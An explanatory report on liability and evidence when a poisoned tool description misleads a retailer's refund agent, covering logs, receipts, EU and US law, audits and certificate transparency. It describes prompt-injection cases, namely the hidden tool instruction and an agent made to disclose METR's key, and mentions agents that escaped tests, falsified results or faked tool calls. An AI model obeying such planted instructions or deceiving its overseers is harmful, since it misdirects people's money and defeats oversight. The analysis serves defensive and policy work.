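MCP could be a natural way to introduce receipts because so many agents and tools already use it. But the current release only recommends logging, and doesn't specify which fields to record, how long to keep the logs or how to protect them from changes. A tool provider can also follow the protocol without signing its replies. Two companies could therefore both follow MCP and still keep records that an investigator can't match to each other.

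Some of the missing information is easy to add. A gateway could count payment calls from the message headers alone, which would reveal that the refund log is missing two entries, but not where the money went.

### Forty receipts and 38 log entries

With signed receipts from the payment provider, the investigator could check each log entry for a receipt and each receipt for a log entry. Every log entry has a receipt, so the log contains no invented refunds, but two of the 40 receipts, worth €240, have no log entry. The 40 look-ups recorded in the retailer's order database also suggest that refunds are missing from the log, but a look-up doesn't always lead to a refund.

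An accountant could find the missing €240 by comparing the log with a bank statement. The receipts would add evidence for each payment that neither the retailer nor the provider could later change unnoticed. They wouldn't explain why the entries were missing, so the investigator would need the other records:

- If a witness had stored a count of 40 refunds after the last payment, somebody deleted two entries later.
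- If the witness had stored 38 but the model company's copies contain 40 refund calls, the agent requested all 40, and the entries disappeared before the witness looked or never existed.
- If the model company has complete copies and they contain only 38 refund calls, the other two orders probably came from somewhere else, such as a person or program with the retailer's credentials.

A payment receipt does not record the tool description that misdirected the money. To have evidence against the address firm, the retailer would also need the firm to have signed each tool list it served. A dishonest firm would prefer not to sign, so the harness would have to refuse any unsigned tool list.

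## What do law and contracts require of each party?

The retailer's harness can refuse an unsigned tool list, but the retailer needs a law or a contract to make the address firm keep its old records, hand them over or repay €4,800. The EU's AI Act has rules on logs and suppliers, but they don't start until December 2027 and cover only high-risk systems, which probably don't include a refund agent.

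### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. A retailer that builds and uses its own refund agent is both provider and deployer. The company behind the language model has its own duties because, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains, the Act regulates the model separately from the agent built on it.

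Article 12 requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the log must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after release and supervise its operation. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification systems, which can pick out a face in a crowd. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk agents must work out for themselves whether to record an account number or the wording of a tool description.

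Article 19 (text from the Future of Life Institute) requires providers to keep logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Both duties cover only logs "under their control", so a deployer doesn't breach Article 26 when a tool provider deletes its own records.

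None of the three articles mentions hash chains, signatures or outside witnesses, so an operator could comply with them using a log that its own staff can edit. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls fall short of Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. That is a plausible reading of an article about traceability, but no court has confirmed it.

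Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents first to the provider and then to the authorities.

### Written agreements with tool suppliers

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, an online copy of the EU AI Act's text as amended in July 2026, the provider of a high-risk AI system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The EU's AI Office may publish model contract terms, but companies won't have to use them.

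If the refund agent were high-risk, the retailer would need such an agreement with the address firm. The agreement could sensibly require notice of changed tool descriptions, although the article doesn't list that duty. An agreement is harder to arrange when an agent finds a new tool while it works. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that AI supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles the Act defines.

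The article exempts suppliers that offer tools to the public under a free and open-source licence, but not suppliers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages the exempt developers to document their work anyway. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that runs open-source software as a paid service. The retailer would buy access to a running server, not a copy of the code, so the address firm could hardly rely on the licence alone. The Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this.

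### Agents outside the high-risk rules

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Or its intended use may be listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as recruitment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but does not include paying refunds for coats.

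A powerful model alone doesn't make an agent high-risk. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the example of an agent that summarises documents and is subject to few duties until someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. The retailer's refund agent could similarly become high-risk if the retailer let it decide which customers may buy on credit. If the retailer had bought the agent as a low-risk product, this change of purpose would also make the retailer its provider, with all of a provider's duties.

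Companies that sell general-purpose agents have more reason to worry about high-risk classification. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system marketed for almost any task counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses. The guidelines are a draft and won't bind anyone, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

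The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act after technical standards and national authorities fell behind schedule. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

| Date | What begins or ends |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | California's limit on the "autonomous AI" defence begins |
| 9 December 2026 | EU countries' deadline for new product liability laws, which cover products placed on the market after this date |
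| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems already in use that are intended for public authorities |

Other systems on the market before the Act's cut-off date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. Operators often replace models and add tools, so they and regulators will probably disagree about which changes are significant.

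### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act sets duties for companies but doesn't give an injured person a right to damages. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) provides that right for some kinds of harm. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from a defective product even if they were not careless. A directive takes effect through national laws, so a claimant must look at the law of the country concerned. In October 2026, governments still had two months to pass those laws. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

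Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system is its manufacturer, and so is a company that develops one for its own use. The rules don't cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any business activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for its defects.

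An online service can count as a component if a product can't perform one of its functions without it. The address tool seems to fit, because the refund agent can't check an address any other way. If the agent's manufacturer authorised or consented to the connection, it is then liable for defects in the tool. The tool's maker is liable too.

The retailer approved three named tools, so it consented to all of them. A developer whose agent finds its own tools could argue that it merely made connections possible, which the Directive doesn't treat as consent. If that argument succeeded, careful approval could increase a company's liability. But the developer could well lose, because courts must also consider how other products can foreseeably affect the agent, and a manufacturer remains liable for harm from a product designed so that it can develop unexpected behaviour.

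It is also uncertain whether the sentence in the address tool's description is part of a product. The Directive excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, so the address firm could argue that it merely published text. The better answer is probably that the text operated as an instruction to software, but the Directive was not written with tool descriptions in mind.

Claimants also get help with evidence. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. This can include a document the defendant has to compile for the purpose, such as a readable timeline drawn from its logs. If the defendant fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. Other presumptions apply:

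- The product is presumed defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A product without the logging functions that the law requires is one example.
- An obvious malfunction during ordinary use also leads to a presumption of defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

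The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Presuming a defect doesn't prove that it caused the damage, although the court will presume the link when the damage is typical of such a defect. The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a customer who sued only the retailer might get the retailer's logs but not the address firm's.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Whoever pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law. A contract can't take away the injured person's rights, but a manufacturer may agree not to seek repayment from a small software company whose component it uses. A company also can't reduce its liability to the injured person by blaming an intruder who exploited the defect.

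A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and normally no more than ten years after the product's release. An operator that deletes its logs after six months, the minimum under the AI Act, could therefore be sued long after it has lost the evidence to defend itself.

None of this gets the forty customers their missing refunds, because the European Union limited compensation to death and injury, damage to property, and loss of data that people don't use for work. Recital 24 excludes purely financial loss. The retailer can't claim for its own loss either, because only natural persons can. If a poisoned tool had instead led a household agent to delete a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of restoring them.

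The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to help people claim against careless users of AI, but abandoned it in 2025. Contracts and national law therefore still govern financial losses.

### Negligence and agency in the United States

In US law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal. The principal is bound by the agent's authorized acts, and an employer is usually liable for wrongs its employees commit at work. An AI agent is not a person, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of the law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. If the retailer were American, a court would probably treat the forty payments as the retailer's own acts.

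Legal responsibility is harder to assign when agents from several companies work together. Srinivasan points out that agency law depends on a principal who authorised the action, and there may be none. She argues that the rules for component makers have a similar weakness, because they rely on somebody having selected the parts in advance.

To win a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the company itself owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused the damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, quotes the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Security researchers had already described poisoned tools and tools that were changed after approval, so a court might find it careless to let an agent move money without checking for either. But US courts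 often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss between parties with no special relationship. A retailer with a contract would usually have to rely on that contract.

California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. It became law in October 2025 and has applied since 1 January 2026. The section it added, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, still allows defendants to dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. According to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, they may also present evidence of other parties' fault. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition narrow.

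In the refund case, the retailer could not defend itself by blaming the agent, but it could argue that the address firm was at fault. AB 316 doesn't specify how to divide the loss between them. Under another California rule, defendants who share fault are each liable for all of a claimant's economic damages, so if the address firm were insolvent, the retailer could have to pay the firm's share as well.

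### What companies must prove about data location

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to send personal data outside Europe if it has a legal basis for the transfer, such as an EU decision that the destination country protects data adequately or a set of standard contract clauses. The company must also be able to show that it follows the rules, which in practice means keeping records of which companies receive the data, in which countries and under what safeguards. Access from outside Europe can count as a transfer even if the data stays on a server in Europe, so evidence of the server's location would cover only part of what the company has to show.

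The Indian central bank's rule on payment data is stricter, and the bank asked payment companies for a report from an approved auditor. The auditor would have to check backups and suppliers as well as any evidence of the server's location.

A contract can require more than the law does. A signed statement from each cloud company might satisfy the retailer's location clause. To cover the tools too, the clause should list them, specify whether it restricts storage, processing or remote access, and name the evidence each supplier must provide. If it doesn't name the evidence, a supplier could meet the clause by repeating its promise.

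### How contracts shift the loss

The retailer can protect itself with clauses such as warranties and indemnities. A warranty is a promise that something is true or will remain true, for example that the address firm won't change a tool description without 14 days' notice. If the firm breaks the promise, the retailer can claim damages. An indemnity is a promise to cover a particular loss, such as any payment misdirected by the firm's tool. The retailer still has to show that the loss falls within the clause, but may not have to prove that the firm was careless.

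Other clauses can make these promises worth much less. Suppose the address service costs €50 a month and the contract limits the firm's liability to one year's fees. The retailer could then recover at most €600 of its €4,800 loss. The contract may also exclude indirect losses, and the parties could argue about whether a misdirected refund is one. Many legal systems don't let a company limit liability for its own deliberate wrongdoing, so the limit might not apply if the firm's director planted the instruction. The retailer would have to prove that, and would again depend on the firm's records to do so.

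A log-sharing clause should require the address firm to keep every version of its tool descriptions, preserve the relevant logs as soon as the retailer reports a problem, and deliver them within a fixed number of days. It should also require both companies to store the same trace number. The retention period should last as long as anyone can bring a claim. The retailer might add that if the firm can't produce an old description, both companies will presume that the firm changed it. This would apply the Directive's idea of a presumption to financial losses that the Directive doesn't cover.

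A small retailer that buys a standard service from a large model company will rarely get such terms. An agent that finds a tool on its own may call it under the provider's published terms, or without any contract that anyone at the retailer has read.

### Insurance and AIUC-1

Insurance can pay for a loss that no supplier will cover, but insurers wrote ordinary policies for people and conventional software. A crime policy may cover the loss when a fraudster tricks an employee into sending money. If the fraudster tricks an AI agent instead, coverage depends on the policy's wording, and the insurer could argue that no employee was deceived. Some insurers are also withdrawing from the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy terms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

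Insurers that do offer cover want to know what the agent can do and how much it could lose before someone stops it. For the refund agent, a daily total would be more useful to them than the €200 limit.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as an attempt to turn such questions into a standard. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Among other things, it requires operators to restrict unsafe tool calls, log the agent's activity, check their suppliers and have an outside party test the agent.

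These requirements are sensible, and a company that shares in the losses has a reason to make the tests strict. But it also has a reason to make certificates easy to obtain, because certified customers buy insurance. A certificate would help the retailer only if the tests included a tool whose description changed after approval, because an agent that had resisted hidden instructions in emails might still obey one in a tool list.

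### Who would pay the €4,800?

The customers have the simplest claim because they returned their coats, and sending money to a stranger doesn't settle the retailer's debt to them. If they bought online in the EU and withdrew from the purchase within the legal period, the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 also requires the retailer to repay them by the same means of payment they used, unless they expressly agreed to another. The law therefore came close to requiring the rule about account numbers that the retailer lacked. The retailer must pay another €4,800, which brings its total to €9,600.

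The retailer can then try to recover the extra €4,800:

| Party | Possible claim by the retailer | Likely reply | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of the account | Return of money received without any right to it | The holder may have vanished | Who controls the account |
| Address-lookup firm | Breach of contract, or fraud if its own staff planted the instruction | An intruder did it; the contract caps liability | Who changed the description, and whether the firm had a duty to protect it |
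| Payment provider | Failure to carry out the orders properly or to give required warnings | It paid the account named in valid orders | Whether forty payments to one account should have triggered a check |
| Model company | The model obeyed an instruction that it should have ignored | Its terms don't promise resistance to hidden instructions | Whether obeying one breaches any duty of care |
| Cloud company | None on these facts | Its machines worked | Little, unless it broke the location clause |
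| Retailer's manager | Carelessness at work | Nobody reported the change | Whether the job included watching for changes; many countries limit what employees owe |

The address firm is the obvious party to sue because the harmful sentence came from its server. If the firm's director wrote the sentence, the retailer has a strong claim, provided it can prove this and the firm has money. If an intruder wrote it, the outcome depends on how well the firm protected its server and what it had promised. The firm could also argue that the retailer contributed to the loss by letting a changed description reach the model without a hash check, and many courts would reduce the damages for that.

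The payment provider is in a stronger position. Under EU payment rules, a provider that sends money to the account number on the order has generally carried out the order correctly, though it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. Since October 2025, providers in the euro area have had to offer to check that the payee's name matches the account number. If that check applied here and the orders carried the customers' names, it should have produced warnings. The provider would have trouble defending itself if it gave no warnings, as would the retailer if its software ignored them.

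The claim against the model company is the least certain. No current model reliably resists hidden instructions, so the company can argue that the retailer should have expected the risk and put limits around the model. The retailer can answer that it could not fix the model itself. Without a specific promise in the contract, the model company would probably win.

If the AI Act's high-risk duties did apply, a breach could lead to a fine or support a claim under national law. But the Act has no formula for dividing €4,800 among these companies.

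### Should the operator bear the loss?

One argument for holding the operator liable comes from the economics of accidents. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Here, that was arguably the retailer, because a few lines of code to compare hashes, or to check the account number against the order, would have prevented the loss no matter who was behind the new sentence. A single liable party is also easier to insure, and it can use its contracts to pass on losses that others cause.

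The same reasoning can place responsibility on other parties. If a thousand retailers use the address tool, better security on the address firm's server may cost less than a thousand hash checks. The model company also has a role, because only it can make the model harder to mislead.

Dividing liability by degree of control would give each company a reason to prevent harm, but somebody has to determine the shares. Suppose a court assigned 70% of the fault (€3,360) to the address firm, 20% (€960) to the retailer and 10% (€480) to the payment provider. If each company owed the customers only its own share and the address firm were insolvent, every customer would lose €84 of the €120. Joint liability avoids this by making the solvent companies pay the address firm's share.

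Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose between joint liability, proportional fault, and a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. She also wants the law to require a record of each hand-off between agents. Without one, dividing liability by control could reward the company with the worst logs.

The two approaches can work together if one applies to customers' claims against the operator and the other to disputes among the companies. Customers should be able to recover their full loss from the operator. The companies should then divide that loss according to what each could have prevented, with a presumption against any company that fails to produce records it had a duty to keep. The retailer could write most of this into its contracts with three known suppliers. For agents that choose their own tools, there may be no contract, in which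 case only legislation could impose the same rule.

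## Who should check the evidence, and at what cost?

The retailer's log contains 38 refunds and the payment provider's contains 40. Someone must obtain and compare both logs to find the difference, and must have no reason to ignore it. Six kinds of checker could do this, and each has a weakness.

| Checker | What it can inspect | Skill | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its prompts, conversations and tool calls | Knows the task best | May have to pay if it finds a fault |
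| Cloud company | Which machines ran, but not protected memory | Strong on machines, weak on the agent's task | Wants to keep the customer, and may sell agents itself |
| Chip maker | Signatures and firmware versions of its own chips | Strongest on hardware | Has to admit flaws in its own product |
| Tool provider | Calls to its own tool | Knows what a normal call looks like | May have caused the harm |
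| Paid auditor | Whatever the contract or a law allows | Depends on whom it employs | Wants the company to hire it again |
| Public body | Whatever the law lets it demand | Often short of specialists | Political pressure; may want the logs for other purposes |

Software can check an attestation report, and the party that will act on the result should choose who runs that software. If the payment provider accepts orders only from attested machines, it should not let the retailer verify the retailer's own machines. A small tool provider may lack the skill to check reports itself, since even Veraison's specialists wrote a module that accepted old TPM quotes. It could buy the service from a chip maker, but that company would be judging its own product. AMD saw no need to act on the second stage of the Milan attack, whereas an independent verifier could refuse Milan chips.

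Comparing records from several companies is harder because each must give the checker access. The payment provider won't open its database to the retailer's staff. An auditor bound by confidentiality might get access, and a public body could demand records even from an unwilling address firm. But a full investigation costs far too much for most disputes. The three people who examined OpenAI's agents used computing credits worth $400,000, dozens of times the retailer's loss of €4,800. For losses that small, software will have to match receipts against log entries, with an auditor testing a sample.

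### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested the effect of this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Auditors hired by the plants often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants polluted less.

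The experiment changed several things at once, so the fee alone may not explain the result. A chimney is also easier to measure again than an agent's past behaviour. Still, the experiment is good evidence that an auditor's independence depends on how the auditor is hired. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), on audits of leading AI developers, also treats payment by the audited company as a risk and considers alternatives.

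A checker can depend on a developer even if it charges no fee. OpenAI supplied the free credits for METR's investigation. An attacker has also stolen free credits from METR, as METR (2026) disclosed. The attacker broke into one of METR's systems and told an agent there to reveal its key for a model provider's service, and the agent complied. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice partly because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing and produce many odd error messages. An auditor that holds logs and keys from several companies would be an even more attractive target.

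The Decoder reports that METR has collected 44 cases in which a major developer's agents went against their users' wishes, escaped from a test or falsified results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, but a developer can currently refuse.

### What the 2026 audit laws cover

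From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require some developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Another law firm, Cooley, compares the Illinois audits to those that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large online platforms in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

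The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor may see all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer can bar it from taking notes or making copies and require it to work on the premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

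The audit mainly tests whether the developer follows its own published plan for preventing catastrophes. That plan must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, so it would have to address agents like the ones OpenAI was testing in July. But the Act defines a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and forty misdirected refunds fall far below that threshold.

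The audit provisions don't mention tool calls or tool providers. An auditor could ask for tool logs to judge whether the plan works, but the provisions don't require the developer to keep any. The Act doesn't cover the retailer, because the retailer hasn't trained a model.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to defeat controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The faked tool calls that investigators found in OpenAI's transcripts were small experiments, so the Act probably would not have required a report on the Hugging Face intrusion.

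California has created rules for checkers but doesn't require anyone to use them. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a state agency to set up a way to designate "independent verification organizations" by 2028. Another law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. After that, only registered auditors may audit the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law.

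Unlike the Illinois Act, these laws are broad enough to cover an agent and its harness. But as long as no state law requires the retailer to log its agent's tool calls, the register doesn't cover an audit of that log. The retailer could hire an unregistered auditor, and any assurance would come from the contract.

AB 1405 has some useful rules that private contracts could copy:

- Auditors can't assess their own work, so a company that installed the retailer's gateway could not audit it.
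- People who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months can't take part in the audit.
- The report must describe material gaps in the evidence or in the auditor's access.
- The auditor keeps the supporting documents for at least ten years.

SB 813 gives companies one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the identified standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. MLex (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported both California laws and the Illinois Act, but want Congress to set national standards for audits. The federal government has promised a voluntary assessment scheme, and critics object that it has kept the details private.

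### An agent with no operator

Suppose someone runs an open model on a home computer and tells the agent to open 50 accounts with the retailer and claim refunds for coats that nobody returned. There is no operator between this person and the tools. The suspect has the only full log and can delete it, and no auditor has a contract to inspect it. Attestation won't help either, because the gaming card in a home computer generally lacks the protection built into data-centre GPUs.

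Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that compute providers and tool providers act when an agent has no operator. A cloud company that notices a very large deployment could find out whether the customer is running agents, then ask for proof of safeguards such as identifiers. This might expose someone running thousands of agents on rented machines. But it can't detect agents on a home computer, and filing 50 false refund claims takes little computing power.

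Tool providers have more influence, because even a home-made agent needs other people's services to do much. A bank, for example, could refuse agents that lack an identifier from a company it trusts. An agent could get around this by using the bank's website as a person would. Chan and colleagues suggest better tests to detect agents posing as people, or requiring proof of human identity for high-risk actions, but note that agents may forge or steal identity documents. They also expect many users to prefer the official interface for agents for its convenience. This would help the bank identify agents used by honest customers, but a thief could still avoid the interface.

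More has happened since then on the tool side than on the compute side. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, supports a scheme called Web Bot Auth, in which an agent signs its web requests with a key that the website can check. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025. That October, Visa introduced a protocol, developed with Cloudflare, that lets shops recognise approved shopping agents. On the compute side, the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report some training of large models, but the proposal didn't address who runs agents.

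These signatures show which company an agent comes from but not what it did elsewhere, and they don't require anyone to keep a log. Many tools require even less evidence, since most of the MCP servers in Padilla's scan lacked OAuth.

The retailer can guard against false claims more simply by waiting until the coat arrives before paying. This works whether the claim comes from a person, an approved agent or a disguised one. When there is no operator, checking the action is more dependable than checking the agent's identity, though it does little to find the person responsible.

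### Limiting who can read the logs

An agent that handles someone's email, shopping and medical appointments produces a log of much of that person's private life. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or operators could use such logs for surveillance, and that an agent's activities may be easier to monitor than a person's because they pass through one company. If compute providers also monitored their customers, the few large cloud companies could observe much of society. For businesses, a log of tool calls may reveal suppliers, prices and unreleased products.

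One response is to store less. An operator can check actions as they happen and block those that break a clear rule, without keeping the conversation. This protects privacy but leaves no record for later investigators.

Another option is to limit access to the records. Chan and colleagues distinguish how much detail the records contain from how many of them someone may see. The records can give only totals, leave out names, or identify people. An investigator might see every record, only those that match an approved search, or only specified records after giving a compelling reason. They suggest that an independent third party could decide whether to grant access to a particular user's data.

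Most steps in checking the refund case require little information. Two totals, 38 and 40, show that entries are missing. Records with each account number replaced by a code would show that all the money went to one account. Only the next step requires the account holder's name, which a court could order the bank to disclose. The customers' names and addresses can stay with the retailer. Removing names doesn't fully protect customers, because someone who knows when a neighbour returned a €120 coat may recognise the entry.

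Chan and colleagues also mention differential privacy, which adds random noise to totals so that nobody can tell whether one person's record is included. It suits statistics about thousands of agents, but it would defeat this check. A common setting adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.4) to each count. The difference between two counts has a standard deviation of √(2 + 2) = 2, as large as the gap between 38 and 40.

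### Refusing agents without proof

If banks and shops accepted only attested agents from approved companies, users would have to choose among those companies. Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who needs an agent that works in a language with little training data, which approved companies might not offer. Approved companies could also log more than their users want. A few chip makers control the keys that attestation depends on, so they would gain influence over which machines can run accepted agents.

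In the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, a company that makes an AI search engine and a browser, each side's argument is hard to separate from its motives. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that the agent in Perplexity's browser shopped on Amazon's site while posing as an ordinary Chrome user. Perplexity replied that an agent should have the same access as the customer it works for, and accused Amazon of bullying a smaller company. A shop has good reason to want to know when software is placing orders, but Amazon also has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells its own shopping assistant.

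Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to limit this power. Tool providers could start with voluntary standards and demand identifiers only for high-risk services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, or only from businesses. Open-source software could let people add identifiers to their own agents, and an independent body could certify them. Courts could also consider compliance when deciding liability. An agent without an identifier would then still have access, but its user would face a greater legal risk.

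For payments, customer approval is an alternative to attestation. EU rules already require banks to have customers approve many online payments and to tie each approval to the amount and the recipient. Someone with a home-made agent could approve each payment in the bank's app, and the bank would not need to know what software proposed it. Approving forty payments a day would be tiresome, so businesses would still have a reason to seek attestation, but an individual would not need an approved chip to buy a train ticket. An address look-up moves no money, so the service that provides it has little reason to demand attestation or customer approval, provided that its own privacy checks are adequate.

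### Who has a reason to pay for receipts

A tool provider that signs receipts has to write the software, guard a key and answer questions about old transactions. The cryptography takes little computation, so the larger burden may be legal, because a customer can use a signed receipt as evidence against the provider. Most of the benefit goes to the operator and to people the agent might harm.

Some providers would gain enough from issuing receipts to do it anyway. A payment company spends money on disputes, and receipts could settle some of them quickly. A large customer can also insist on receipts or pay extra for them. Neither reason applies to a small address firm whose customers pay €50 a month and have never asked for receipts. Reid and colleagues identify coordination gaps of this general kind, which neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close.

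### How browsers made logging compulsory

Websites once had a similar problem. Certificate authorities vouch for websites' identities, and browsers trusted any certificate signed by any of a large number of these authorities. In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one to impersonate Google to users at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

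The Google engineers Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper proposed a remedy in *Certificate Transparency* (2013). An authority submits each new certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to list it. The website presents these promises with its certificate, and the browser checks them. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never ordered.

Certificate authorities had little reason to log certificates voluntarily, since the logs expose their mistakes, so browser makers required logging before they would trust a certificate. Chrome began with one expensive class of certificates in 2015 and extended the rule to all new public certificates from 30 April 2018. Apple followed later that year, and Firefox in 2025. In 2015, Google used the logs to discover that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for Google's domains without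 permission, and browsers later stopped accepting Symantec's certificates.

The browser's check encourages complete records because an unlogged certificate is of little use. Payments could work the same way if banks refused to settle an agent's payment without a logged receipt, as Figuera suggests. But four differences make tool calls a harder case:

- A few browsers reach nearly all websites' visitors. No application yet has that position among agents, although payment networks come close for purchases.
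- A certificate is public anyway, while a tool call may contain a medical question. Even certificate logs reveal the names of internal websites that companies would prefer to hide.
- The work fell mainly on the authorities. For agents, it would fall on thousands of tool providers, many of them small. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, helped websites by issuing certificates free and automatically, and Chan and colleagues see it as a model for agent identifiers.
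- Google can recognise a certificate that it never requested. A customer usually can't recognise a suspicious entry in a log of encrypted receipts.

Tool descriptions suit public logging better than tool calls do, because the same description usually goes to many customers and contains no personal data. The applications that run agents could reject any description that lacks a public log's promise to include it. The address firm would then have had to submit its new sentence to the log before the refund agent could read it, and the retailer could later have proved the wording and the date without the firm's help.

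Logging alone would not have stopped the first refund, because a log records harmful text just as it records a false certificate. The retailer would still need its own hash check to block the changed tool. Someone would also have to read the log, although one alert customer or researcher could warn everyone who used the same address service.

The makers of the most popular agent applications could begin without new laws. They would need to agree on which logs to trust and give small tool providers free software for submitting descriptions. Google had unusual advantages when it introduced logging for certificates, because it made a leading browser, ran some of the logs and employed the people who designed the system. Even so, Chrome didn't require all new certificates to be logged until almost five years after the specification was published.
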